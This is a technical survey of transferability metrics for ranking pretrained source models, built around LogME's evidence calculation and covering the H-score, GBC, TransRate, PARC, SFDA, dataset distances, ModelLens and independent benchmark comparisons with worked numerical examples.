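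With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the formulas give $A = 5$, $m = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.8$. The predictions are 0.4 for the first two examples and −0.4 for the others, so the squared error is 1.04. The first update gives $\alpha = 0.8/0.16 = 5$ and $\beta = 3.2/1.04 = 3.08$. The next three rounds give $\alpha$ = 5.63, 5.85 and 5.94, and with further rounds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ approach 6 and 3.

To check that the updates settle there, put $\alpha=6$ and $\beta=3$ into the formulas:

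- $A = 6 + 3\times4 = 18$ and $m = 3\times2/18 = 1/3$
- $\gamma = 12/18 = 2/3$
- squared error $= 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9 = 10/9$
- new $\alpha = (2/3)/(1/9) = 6$ and new $\beta = (10/3)/(10/9) = 3$

Ordinary least squares would have given the feature a weight of 1/2. The prior pulls it down to 1/3.

A second source model has a feature with the values (1, −1, −1, 1). This feature is useless, because $F^\top y = 0$ and so $m = 0$. The update for $\alpha$ then divides by zero. In effect $\alpha$ grows without limit, which fixes the weight at zero, and only the noise is left to explain the labels. Its best value is $\beta = 4/2 = 2$. The terms of the formula for the two models are:

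| Term | Feature (1, 1, −1, −1) | Feature (1, −1, −1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level | −1.479 | −2.289 |
| Misfit | −1.667 | −2.000 |
| Size of weights | −0.333 | 0 |
| Flexibility | −0.549 | 0 |
| Total log evidence | −4.028 | −4.289 |
| LogME (total divided by 4) | −1.007 | −1.072 |

The useful feature wins because its better fit is worth more than the 0.882 it pays for the size and flexibility of its weight.

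In the example below, one model has several features, which shows how evidence and likelihood differ. The third column is the average log-likelihood under the best weights and noise level.

| Features | Smallest squared error | Best average log-likelihood | LogME |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) only | 1 | −0.726 | −1.007 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) only | 2 | −1.072 | −1.072 |
| Both | 1 | −0.726 | −1.072 |
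| Both, plus (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | no upper limit | −1.072 |

The four features in the last row can reproduce any four labels exactly, so the likelihood rises without limit as the assumed noise approaches zero. LogME nevertheless gives this model the same score as one with no useful features.

The third row shows a drawback. Adding a useless feature removes the useful one's whole advantage, because a single $\alpha$ governs all the weights and the model can't switch off the useless feature and keep the useful one. The effect is extreme here because there are only four examples. With enough data, the benefit of the useful feature would outweigh the penalty for the useless one.

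### From numbers to classes

The evidence has no exact formula when labels are categories, so LogME one-hot encodes them into $K$ columns, one for each class. Column $k$ contains 1 for the examples in class $k$ and 0 for all the others. LogME treats each column as a separate regression problem with its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then averages the $K$ scores. It handles tasks with several numerical outputs in the same way, with one regression for each output.

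Regression on class labels only approximates classification. The target for the correct class is 1, so the regression penalizes a prediction of 1.5 as much as a prediction of 0.5, even though 1.5 favors the correct class more strongly.

One-hot labels also give LogME a floor that depends on the number of classes. If the features are useless and the $C$ classes are equally common, each column has an average square of $1/C$, the best $\beta$ is $C$, and the score is

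$$\frac12\log\frac{C}{2\pi} - \frac12 .$$

If the classes are balanced and the linear model's weights are all zero, the LogME score is −1.07 for two classes, −0.27 for ten and 0.88 for 100. The score can be positive because it is the logarithm of a probability density, which, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

The floor rises with the number of classes, while accuracy tends to fall. This probably explains why LogME had a weighted tau of −0.78 when Agostinelli and colleagues ranked target tasks with different numbers of classes. *ETran* (2023), which ranked target datasets for each of 11 source models, also reports a low average weighted tau for LogME, −0.020, compared with 0.224 for LEEP. LogME values are therefore not comparable across target datasets.

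The floor also helps explain why scores on one dataset can be close together. For an aircraft dataset with 100 classes, the floor is 0.884, and the ten ImageNet models that You et al. tested scored between 0.934 and 0.953. Most of each score comes from the number of classes, and only the remainder depends on the source model.

### Making it fast

Computing LogME directly would be about as slow as fine-tuning. For every class, each update inverts the $D\times D$ matrix $A$ and multiplies the result by $F^\top$. For typical values ($D$ and $K$ about 1,000, $n$ about 10,000), this takes around $10^{13}$ operations in total.

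The faster version starts with a single decomposition, $F^\top F = V\,\text{diag}(\sigma)\,V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are the directions belonging to the eigenvalues. Adding $\alpha I$ doesn't change these directions, so

$$A^{-1} = V\Lambda^{-1}V^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \text{diag}(\alpha+\beta\sigma).$$

Inverting $A$ now only means taking the reciprocals of $D$ numbers. The second saving comes from the order of multiplication. Since $y$ is a single column, working from right to left in

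$$m = \beta\,V\big(\Lambda^{-1}(V^\top(F^\top y))\big)$$

multiplies a matrix by a vector at every step and never multiplies two large matrices together. The decomposition doesn't involve the labels, so one decomposition serves all the classes and all the updates.

The complexity falls from $O(KD^3+nKD^2)$ to $O(KD^2+nKD+D^3+nD^2)$. With the same typical values, that is about $2\times10^{10}$ operations, roughly 500 times fewer than before. You et al. measured a running time around 100 times shorter.

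### Results on image classification

The main experiment ranked ten ImageNet classifiers on nine image datasets. You et al. fine-tuned every model on every dataset, with a full search over learning rates and weight decays, and compared the accuracies with the LogME scores. The last two columns of this table give the accuracies of the model LogME ranked first and the best model in the pool.

| Target dataset | Weighted tau | Model ranked first | Its accuracy | Best accuracy |
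|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.54 | Inception v3 | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Birds (Birdsnap) | 0.67 | Inception v3 | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Objects (Caltech) | 0.70 | Inception v3 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Cars | 0.65 | ResNet-152 | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | ResNet-152 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.79 | ResNet-152 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Textures (DTD) | 0.48 | ResNet-152 | 75.4% | 77.2% |
| Pets | 0.58 | Inception v3 | 93.5% | 94.5% |
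| Scenes (SUN) | 0.86 | ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 66.0% |

Weighted tau was about 0.5 at its lowest and rounded to 0.7 or more on six of the nine datasets. LogME's top-ranked model was the best model on six datasets and trailed the best by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points on the other three.

This is a good result, but the pool made it easier to achieve, because Inception v3 and ResNet-152 were the best models on every dataset. LogME always ranked one of them first. Always choosing Inception v3 would have lost an average of 0.30 points, slightly less than the 0.34 points lost by following LogME. Nobody could have been sure of that beforehand, but these nine datasets provide little evidence of how well LogME adapts its choice to the task.

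LogME's ranking also had some large errors lower down. On the aircraft dataset, NASNet-A Mobile tied for the third-highest LogME score, but its accuracy of 72.8% was the lowest by ten points.

The top of that ranking may also be fragile. In their code repository, You and colleagues show an example ranking for the same aircraft dataset, in which Inception v3 scores 0.940 instead of 0.953 and comes eighth out of eleven. The other nine scores match the published ones to three decimal places. One possible cause is image size, since Inception v3 was designed for larger images than the others. A user who followed this example would choose ResNet-152 and lose 3.5 points of accuracy.

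You et al. compared LogME with LEEP and NCE in the same experiment. LogME had a higher weighted tau than LEEP on eight datasets and than NCE on seven. They later disclosed in the repository that bugs in their code had affected the LEEP and NCE figures, and released corrected code and results. The published margins are therefore not a reliable guide to how much better LogME is.

Reading weighted tau as the probability of ordering a pair of models correctly can make LogME look more accurate than it was. On the aircraft dataset, the weighted tau of 0.54 would mean a 77% probability, but LogME ordered only 30 of the 45 pairs correctly (67%), with one more pair tied. *Evidence > Intuition* (2022), an independent test of LogME on language models, also reads weighted tau this way.

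### Results on other kinds of task

The regression test used dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, in which the model predicts a shape's size, orientation and two position coordinates. With the same ten ImageNet models, the weighted tau between LogME and the negated squared error after fine-tuning was 0.84. LEEP and NCE can't score this task because it has no target classes.

The next test used four models pretrained on unlabelled images: three versions of MoCo, and SimCLR. LogME ranked all four correctly on the aircraft dataset and the three MoCo versions correctly on dSprites, where SimCLR failed to train. The order of the MoCo versions differed between the two tasks, so no fixed ranking could have matched both. But with so few models, random scores would put three in the right order one time in six, and four one time in 24.

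For language, Kaichao You and colleagues used LogME to rank popular pretrained models such as RoBERTa and ALBERT on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language understanding tests. They compared the rankings with accuracies published by Hugging Face instead of fine-tuning the models themselves. LogME ranked the models perfectly on three tasks, but each of those rankings covered only four models. Its weighted tau on the other four tasks ranged from 0.53 to 0.73. On the one task with results for all eight models, LogME placed ELECTRA-small, the second most accurate, second from last.

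### Cost

| | Tuned fine-tuning | Extracting features only | LogME, including extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on the aircraft dataset | 161,000 s, 6.3 GB | 37 s, 43 MB | 50 s, 53 MB |
| Distilled RoBERTa on a GLUE task | 100,200 s, 88 GB | 1,130 s, 1.2 GB | 1,157 s, 1.2 GB |

LogME was about 3,200 times faster than fine-tuning for the image model and 86 times faster for the language model. Extracting the features took about three-quarters of LogME's time for the image model and nearly all of it for the language model. The remaining calculation took 13 seconds for the image model and 27 seconds for the language model.

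The 3,200-fold speedup is relative to a full search over fine-tuning settings. If that search ran all 49 combinations, a single fine-tuning run took about 3,300 seconds, and LogME was about 66 times faster than one run. The full search is the fairer comparison, because poorly chosen settings can make a good source model look bad.

### Features before fine-tuning

LogME's main limitation is that it scores a network's features as they are before fine-tuning. Two networks with equally good frozen features get the same score, even if one would improve much more during fine-tuning. The evidence calculation protects against overfitting a linear layer, but it doesn't account for how the features beneath that layer will change.

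Kaichao You and colleagues argue that more elaborate fine-tuning methods usually improve all the models without changing their order, so a ranking based on ordinary fine-tuning should still apply. They support this with results for one such method on three datasets, each at four sampling rates.

The journal follow-up, *Ranking and Tuning Pre-trained Models* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2022), still ranks models by the maximum evidence of the labels given features from before fine-tuning. Its main addition is B-Tuning, a way to use several top-ranked models together. A user picks one network to train, for example a ResNet-50 that is small enough to deploy, and the highest-ranked models, which can have different architectures, act as its teachers during fine-tuning. B-Tuning reuses the average weights $m$ that LogME already computed for each teacher. You, Liu and colleagues recommend three teachers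 as a good general choice.

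## What do the other metrics measure, and can they score a pretraining dataset?

LogME measures how well a linear model explains the target labels from frozen features. Most other metrics use the same features and labels to measure how far apart the classes are, whether images with the same label resemble each other, or how separable the features would become after some training. All of these metrics score a trained source model. Scoring a pretraining dataset instead requires either the source data itself or a set of source models that differ only in their pretraining data.

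### The H-score: separation between classes

Bao and colleagues introduced the H-score in 2019. It compares the variation between classes with the total variation in the features. Let $\Sigma^f$ be the covariance matrix of the frozen features, and let $\Sigma^z$ be the covariance matrix after replacing each image's features with the average for its class. The score is

$$H = \operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma^f)^{-1}\,\Sigma^z\big),$$

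where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries.

With a single feature, the H-score is the between-class variance divided by the total variance. Suppose that for four images labelled *a, a, b, b*, one source model returns the feature values 3, 1, −1, −3 and another returns 3, −1, 1, −3. The total variance is 5 for both. The first model's class averages are 2 and −2, so its between-class variance is 4 and its H-score is 0.8. The second model's class averages are 1 and −1, so its between-class variance is 1 and its H-score is 0.2.

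With many features, multiplying by the inverse covariance corrects for redundancy, so ten copies of one useful feature score no higher than one copy. For $C$ classes, the score ranges from 0 to $C-1$ and measures how well a least-squares regression on the features can predict the classes. Ding and colleagues consider this its main drawback, because classifiers rarely train on a least-squares objective.

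### What goes wrong with more features than images

The original H-score formula requires inverting the covariance matrix of the source model's features, which is impossible when the model produces more features than the target dataset has images. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, but across 250 images they can vary in at most 249 directions. The estimated variance in every other direction is zero, so the matrix has no inverse. Bao and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse, which skips the directions with zero variance.

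The H-score computed with the pseudo-inverse cannot distinguish between source models here. With so many features, a regression fits any labels perfectly, so every source model gets the maximum score of $C-1$, which is 4 for a task with five classes.

*Newer is not always better* (Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2021) showed the inflation on artificial data with ten classes and 1,000 features, half of which were noise. The H-score on small samples was about 75 times its value on a million examples.

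Their repair is shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance with a much simpler matrix:

$$\Sigma^f_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma^f + \alpha\,\sigma I, \qquad H_\alpha = \operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma^f_\alpha)^{-1}(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma^z\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the average variance of the features, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the variances along four directions are 3, 1, 0 and 0, so $\sigma = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ they become 2.6, 1, 0.2 and 0.2. No variance is now zero, so the inverse exists, and directions in which the data barely vary no longer distort the score. $\Sigma^z$ is multiplied by $(1-\alpha)$ because the total covariance is the sum of the within-class and between-class parts, and if only the total were shrunk, the parts would no longer add up to it.

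The data also determine $\alpha$, through a formula that estimates the value with the smallest expected squared error:

$$\alpha^* \simeq \min\left\{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert f_if_i^\top-\Sigma^f\rVert^2}{\lVert \Sigma^f-\sigma I\rVert^2},\ 1\right\}.$$

The numerator is large when covariance estimates from individual examples vary widely, and small samples make the whole expression larger. *Transferability Metrics for Object Detection* (2023) uses the same score and identifies the formula as the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, a standard statistical tool.

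Ibrahim and colleagues tested the repair by ranking small target tasks, mostly with head retraining. On balanced five-class tasks from CIFAR-100, with ResNet-50 as the source model, the Pearson correlation with accuracy rose from 0.03 to 0.87. They describe the gain as up to 80% in absolute terms, meaning 0.8 in correlation, but some gains were larger. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation rose from −0.29 to 0.73.

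These gains apply to choosing among target tasks. When the same researchers ranked nine source models for transfer to CIFAR-100 by head retraining, shrinkage alone raised the correlation only from −0.19 to 0.02. The models' scores are hard to compare because the number of features varies from 1,024 for MobileNet to 4,096 for VGG19. Projecting every model's features onto 128 random directions before computing the score raised the correlation to 0.86. Anyone using the H-score to choose a source model therefore needs both shrinkage and projection.

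Ibrahim and colleagues report that the repaired score is also 3 to 10 times faster than LogME, though the timings were nearly equal at 5,000 features (373 milliseconds for the repaired score and 392 for LogME).

### GBC: overlap between classes

The Gaussian Bhattacharyya coefficient (GBC) measures how much the target classes overlap in the feature space. Pándy, Agostinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability*, compute it in three steps. They compress the frozen features to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis, fit one Gaussian to each class, and add up the overlaps between all pairs of classes. For classes $i$ and $j$ with means $\mu_i, \mu_j$ and covariances $\Sigma_i, \Sigma_j$, the Bhattacharyya distance is

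$$D_B(i,j) = \tfrac18(\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j) + \tfrac12\ln\frac{|\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_i||\Sigma_j|}}, \qquad \Sigma = \tfrac12(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j).$$

The overlap is $e^{-D_B}$, which is 1 for identical Gaussians and approaches 0 as they separate. The score is minus the total overlap:

$$\text{GBC} = -\sum_{i\neq j} e^{-D_B(i,j)} .$$

In the four-image example, each class of the first model has a variance of 2, so $D_B = 16/(8\times2) = 1$ and the overlap is 0.37. The sum counts the pair in both orders, so the GBC is −0.74. The second model has a variance of 8 in each class, an overlap of 0.94 and a GBC of −1.88.

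Estimating a full covariance matrix for each class would run into the same shortage of data as the H-score, since some datasets have only about 30 images per class. For image classification, Pándy and colleagues therefore give each class a single variance shared by all 64 dimensions. In their tests on CIFAR-10, this worked better than a separate variance for each dimension or a full matrix.

As a side effect of the simplification, GBC treats two classes with the same centre but different spreads as well separated, because of the second term of the distance. With variances of 1 and 4 in 64 dimensions, the overlap is below 0.001, yet no linear head could tell the classes apart. If the classes are Gaussian, GBC bounds the error of the best possible classifier on frozen features, but that classifier need not be linear.

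GBC is still used, sometimes in altered form. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) computes it on chest X-rays, along with the H-score, LogME and several other metrics, but sums the distances $D_B$ instead of the overlaps. With two classes, as in that study, both versions give the same ranking. With three or more, one very distant class could raise the sum of distances while two other classes still overlap completely.

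### TransRate: shared information

TransRate estimates the mutual information between features and labels, meaning how much knowing an image's features reduces the uncertainty about its label. Computing this directly is impractical with hundreds of features. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation*, replace it with the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits it takes to store a set of features within a small error $\epsilon$:

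$$R(Z,\epsilon) = \tfrac12\log\det\Big(I+\tfrac{1}{n\epsilon}ZZ^\top\Big), \qquad \text{TransRate} = R(Z,\epsilon)-\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{n_c}{n}R(Z^c,\epsilon).$$

$Z$ holds the features of all $n$ images, shifted to have an average of zero, and $Z^c$ holds those of the $n_c$ images in class $c$. The score is high when the features vary a lot overall but little within each class. Computing it requires no optimization, and it works on the output of any layer, so it can also help decide how many of a network's layers to transfer.

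The coding rate is a poor substitute in some simple cases because the formula does not subtract each class's mean from its features. Suppose every image of class *a* has the feature vector (1, 0), every image of class *b* has (−1, 0), and the two classes are the same size. The features identify the class perfectly, so the true mutual information is $\log 2$. But the coding rate of each class equals the overall rate, so TransRate is 0.

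Suppose class *a* sits at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and class *b* at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No linear head can separate them, but TransRate is about 3.2 with the default settings. The formula depends more on whether classes occupy different directions than on whether they lie in different places. Huang and colleagues add a projection when comparing different source datasets or architectures. It is built from the inverse covariance and the class averages, essentially the ingredients of the H-score.

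### PARC: similarity between pairs of images

*Scalable Diverse Model Selection for Accessible Transfer Learning* (2021) derives Pairwise Annotation Representation Comparison (PARC) from an older method that compared a source model with a probe model trained on the target data. PARC replaces the probe model with the labels, so it needs no training, and it doesn't model the classes.

PARC compares two tables of distances, each covering every pair of images. One contains distances based on the correlation between the images' feature vectors, and the other contains the distances between their labels, written as vectors. The score is the Spearman rank correlation between the two tables, which is high when images with similar labels have similar features.

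With one-hot labels, a pair of images either shares a class or doesn't, so the label distances take only two values. Because of these ties, the highest possible correlation is about $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of pairs that share a class. This maximum is 0.87 for two equally sized classes, 0.52 for ten and 0.17 for 100. It is the same for every source model on one target dataset, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but PARC scores from different target datasets aren't comparable. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of images, and 1,000 images make 499,500 pairs.

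### SFDA and NCTI: approximating fine-tuning

All the metrics so far measure features before fine-tuning, which is LogME's main limitation. Two later metrics are designed to account for how fine-tuning changes the features.

Self-challenging Fisher discriminant analysis (SFDA), from *Not All Models Are Equal* (2022), relies on the observation that fine-tuning pulls the classes apart. It imitates this with a linear projection $U$ that makes the class averages as distant as possible relative to the spread within classes:

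$$\max_U \frac{|U^\top S_B U|}{|U^\top \tilde S_W U|}, \qquad S_B=\sum_{c=1}^{C}n_c(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top .$$

$S_B$ measures the scatter between classes, and $\tilde S_W$ measures the scatter within them, with some shrinkage. SFDA then scores the projected features by the probability they give to the correct labels. A second pass puts more weight on images that are hard to tell apart. The calculation uses matrix operations and no gradient training.

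SFDA's projection can overfit in the same way as the H-score. In *On dataset transferability in medical image classification*, Juodelyte, Ferrante and colleagues (2024) applied SFDA to two-class tasks with 100 training images per class and 512 features per image. The projection collapsed each class almost to a single point. SFDA gave every source model a score of 1.0 on both two-class datasets, so it could not rank the models.

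NCTI (2023) measures how far a source model is from neural collapse on the target dataset. Neural collapse is a pattern that tends to appear late in a classifier's training, when features gather tightly around their class averages and the averages become evenly spaced. Juodelyte and colleagues describe the score as a combination of the spread within classes, the features' geometry relative to the evenly spaced arrangement, and the accuracy of assigning each image to the nearest class average.

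Neither metric observes any fine-tuning. SFDA stands in for it with one linear transformation, and NCTI with the distance to an expected end point.

### Comparing pretraining datasets directly

Wang and colleagues distinguish model transferability from dataset transferability, which concerns two datasets regardless of the source model. The distinction matters to a hospital deciding whether to pretrain on X-rays or skin photographs, because there are no frozen features to score until someone trains a model on each.

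Optimal transport offers one way to compare the datasets themselves. It treats each dataset as a pile of earth and calculates the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. In the optimal transport dataset distance (2020), moving a source example $(x,y)$ onto a target example $(x',y')$ costs

$$d^2 = \lVert x-x'\rVert^2 + W_2^2(P_y,P_{y'}).$$

The first term compares the two inputs. In the second, $P_y$ is the distribution of the examples labelled $y$, and $W_2$ is a transport distance between two such distributions. Two labels are therefore close if their images look alike, even if their names are unrelated. The dataset distance is the lowest total transport cost of any plan that matches all the examples.

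Pándy and colleagues list practical drawbacks of transport-based scores. They require the source dataset, which is often private, and the amount of calculation grows with the square of the number of examples. One variant combines a transport distance with NCE, and it needs target tasks with known transfer results to learn the weights.

Another problem is that the distance between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 is the same in both directions, but a network pretrained on ImageNet's million photographs should help with CIFAR-10 far more than one pretrained on CIFAR-10 would help with ImageNet. A distance also doesn't account for the architecture or the training procedure.

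Task2Vec (2019) represents each dataset as a vector. It runs the dataset through a probe network pretrained on ImageNet and records the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight. Datasets that depend on similar weights get similar vectors, and the distance between vectors estimates how related the tasks are. The vectors have the same length whatever the number of classes. The method requires some training on each dataset, and the result depends on the choice of probe network.

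### Holding the architecture fixed

The alternative is to pretrain copies of one architecture on different datasets and apply a transferability metric to the copies. Because the architecture is the same, differences in their scores mostly reflect the pretraining data. Pándy and colleagues did this with 17 image segmentation datasets, training the same network on each and ranking the other 16 as sources for each target. GBC identified the best source for 11 of the 17 targets. A direct measure of similarity, the average distance from each target image to its nearest source image, identified the best source for seven.

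Juodelyte and colleagues ran a larger test on medical images. They started with ResNet-18 models, each pretrained on one of 15 source datasets: ImageNet, a radiology collection called RadImageNet, 12 small medical datasets, and a mixture of the small datasets that left out the target. They fine-tuned the models on 11 target tasks with 100 training images per class. A separate comparison covered nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet. The study took more than 20,000 training runs.

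Neither the size of a pretraining dataset nor its similarity to the target reliably identified the best source. On seven of nine targets, a breast ultrasound dataset with 546 training images was a better source than an abdominal scan dataset with 13,932. On a pneumonia task that uses chest X-rays, pretraining on other chest X-rays gave an AUC (a measure of how well a classifier separates the classes) of 93.3 out of 100, compared with 93.9 for retinal scans and 98.4 for ImageNet.

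Scoring the copies by their frozen features introduces its own bias. A network pretrained on the target dataset usually has the features that best separate that dataset's classes, so the metric ranks the target as its own best source. But a network pretrained on a larger and more varied dataset often does better.

To reduce this bias, Juodelyte and colleagues multiply a measure of feature quality by a measure of adaptability. They use a single backward pass to calculate how the weights would change in training, and define adaptability as the size of the change in the network's second layer relative to its first. Their score agreed best with the fine-tuned results on eight of the 11 targets, although its lead over LEEP, N-LEEP, LogME and PARC was not statistically significant. In the comparison of architectures, it mostly ranked the models in reverse.

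A ranking of source datasets from one architecture may not hold for another. Wang and colleagues suggest that architecture makes little difference if the network is large enough and well trained. A dataset's transferability could then be defined as the score of the best model trained on it. The medical results don't support this for networks of ordinary size. On a retinal scan task, replacing ImageNet with the best other pretraining dataset raised ResNet-18's AUC from 92.6 to 96.9, while replacing ResNet-18 with EfficientNetV2, still pretrained on ImageNet, raised it to 99.0. The study pretrained the other eight architectures only on ImageNet, so it doesn't show whether they would rank the source datasets in the same order.

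### Learning from leaderboards

*ModelLens* avoids running the candidates on the target dataset. It is a recommender system, similar to those that suggest films, trained on 1.62 million published results covering about 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets. Its inputs are the names and descriptions of models, descriptions of datasets, the type of task, the performance measure, and each model's size and architecture family. The score has two parts:

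$$s = \frac{s_{\text{prior}}(\text{size, family}) + s_{\text{residual}}(\text{model, dataset, task, measure})}{\tau}.$$

The first part captures general trends, such as larger models doing better, and the second captures how well a particular model suits a particular dataset. The number $\tau$ sets the scale. Training uses the order of the models within each combination of dataset, task and measure, since accuracies and error rates are on different scales. Training also hides the identities of some models and datasets at random, which forces the system to rely on descriptions and prepares it for models and datasets it has never seen.

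On 609 datasets absent from training, the weighted tau was 0.745, and the top recommendation was the best model 27% of the time. On 375 new models, the weighted tau fell to 0.402, and the top recommendation was the best model less than 1% of the time. The system is therefore better at shortlisting known models for a new task than at assessing a new model.

On eight image datasets of the kind used to test LogME, ModelLens had an average weighted tau of 0.369, compared with 0.229 for LogME, 0.157 for the H-score and 0.011 for Task2Vec. Adding the candidates' features on the target data raised ModelLens's average to 0.609. The published results mix fine-tuned models with models used without fine-tuning, so the ranking reflects reported performance more than the benefit of fine-tuning. ModelLens also ranks finished models, so it can't score a dataset until someone has pretrained a model on it.

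### Predicting side effects in language models

Fine-tuning a language model on one subject can make it worse at others. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that estimates, before any fine-tuning, on which subjects the model's performance will change most. The score compares target subjects for a fixed model and fine-tuning dataset, so it doesn't rank source models.

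The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list tends to respond to one recognizable concept. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics problems changed relatively few of these positions, with the 100 most affected accounting for 25% of the total change.

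The score has two steps. The first predicts which positions will change by placing a few worked answers from the fine-tuning dataset in the model's prompt and recording the positions that move most. For Qwen, 57 of the 100 positions chosen this way were among the 100 that changed most in actual fine-tuning. The second step measures how strongly those positions respond to each subject. In the more reliable version, this is the change when worked answers from that subject enter the prompt:

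$$\text{STS}(\text{subject}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{j\in D_N}\big\lVert h_j(\text{examples},x)-h_j(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

$D_N$ is the set of $N$ selected positions, $h_j$ is the value at position $j$, and the average is over questions $x$ from the subject.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on 817 mathematics problems and measured the change in accuracy on subjects from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 fields. The Pearson correlation between this score and the size of the change was above 0.75 for all three models. When they fine-tuned Qwen on programming data and on health data instead, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.71.

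These correlations would probably be lower across all subjects, because the main test included only those with the largest and smallest changes. The score also predicts the size of a change but not its direction. That matters little when nearly every subject gets worse, as happened here, but Qwen's accuracy in biology rose by 1.5 points. The correlation was low for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards instead of model answers, because the first step picked the wrong positions. The method also requires a sparse autoencoder for the model.

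### What each score needs

| Score | Inputs | Target labels | Source data | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEEP | Source model's output probabilities on target inputs | Yes | No | Target dataset |
| LogME, H-score, GBC, TransRate, PARC, SFDA, NCTI | Frozen features of target inputs | Yes | No | Target dataset, plus the architecture when comparing pretraining datasets |
| Juodelyte and colleagues' score | Frozen features and one backward pass | Yes | No | Target dataset and architecture |
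| Optimal transport dataset distance | Examples from both datasets | Yes | Yes, with labels | The way of representing inputs; no source model |
| Task2Vec | Probe network and some training on each dataset | Yes | Yes, to compute its vector | Probe network |
| ModelLens | Descriptions and published results | No | No | Target dataset, task and performance measure |
| Sparse-autoencoder score | Sparse autoencoder, fine-tuning examples with answers, questions from each subject | A few worked answers per subject | Fine-tuning dataset only | Language model and fine-tuning dataset |

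## How well do these scores rank source models in practice?

Most results so far come from the papers that introduced the metrics, and each paper chose its own models, datasets and measure of agreement between scores and actual performance. Their conclusions often conflict. For example, LogME beat LEEP in the LogME paper but lost to it in the GBC paper. Several groups have since tested the metrics independently and found that the scores often give some indication of which source model will do best, but that simple rules that ignore the target data frequently do as well or better.

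### No metric wins everywhere

Agostinelli and colleagues compared LEEP, N-LEEP, LogME, GBC and the H-score while varying the pool of source models, the target dataset and the measure of agreement.

One scenario was choosing a source dataset for semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of an image. The researchers trained the same network on each of 17 datasets and fine-tuned each copy on the other 16, mostly with only 150 target images. For every target, they formed all 4,368 possible pools of 11 source models and evaluated the rankings with four measures: Pearson correlation, plain tau, weighted tau, and the accuracy of the top-ranked model divided by that of the best model. Combining the targets, pools and measures gives about 297,000 experiments. A second scenario, choosing among 19 ImageNet architectures for nine image classification tasks, added 418,000 more.

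The total of 715,000 overstates the amount of independent evidence, because it comes from 272 source–target pairs in the first scenario and 171 in the second, and any two pools of 11 models drawn from 16 share at least six models.

To find out which choice matters most, the researchers took pairs of experiments that differed in only one choice and computed tau between the two resulting rankings of the five metrics:

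| What differs between the two experiments | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Measure of agreement | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of source models | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A tau of 0.23 means that about six in ten pairs of metrics rank in the same order on two target datasets, which is little better than chance. The pool figures are probably too high because the pools overlap.

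The next table gives the percentage of experiments in which each metric came first. The last two columns split the classification results by measure.

| Metric | Segmentation, all measures | Classification, all measures | Classification, weighted tau | Classification, accuracy of top-ranked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogME | 56 | 17 | 8 | 53 |
| N-LEEP | 4 | 73 | 80 | 30 |
| H-score | 18 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
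| GBC | 13 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| LEEP | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

N-LEEP was the worst metric for choosing a segmentation dataset and the best for choosing a classification architecture. Even within classification, N-LEEP is the better choice for someone who cares about the whole ranking, while LogME is better for someone who will use only the top-ranked model. Win rates also don't measure how well a metric ranks models, since a metric can come first with a weighted tau of 0.2.

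### A fixed order beats every metric

Singh and colleagues examined the benchmark that most papers on these metrics use. It has 11 source models, all pretrained on ImageNet: four ResNets, three DenseNets, GoogLeNet, Inception v3, MobileNet and MNASNet. They used a single fixed order of the models for every target dataset. The order runs roughly from large to small and alternates between ResNets and DenseNets, starting with ResNet-152, DenseNet-201 and ResNet-101. The table gives the weighted tau on six datasets.

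| Ranking method | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBC | −0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| TransRate | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| SFDA | −0.22 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| H-score | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| N-LEEP | −0.51 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| LogME | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Fixed order | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The fixed order did best on five of the six datasets and tied with the H-score on CIFAR-10.

It works because the reference ranking barely changes from one dataset to the next. ResNet-152 came first on eight of the benchmark's ten datasets, and the runner-up was always ResNet-152, DenseNet-201 or ResNet-101. Weighted tau also gives more weight to pairs that include the best model, which account for 40% of the total weight in a pool of 11. A ranking that puts the best model first and orders the other ten at random therefore has an average weighted tau of 0.40.

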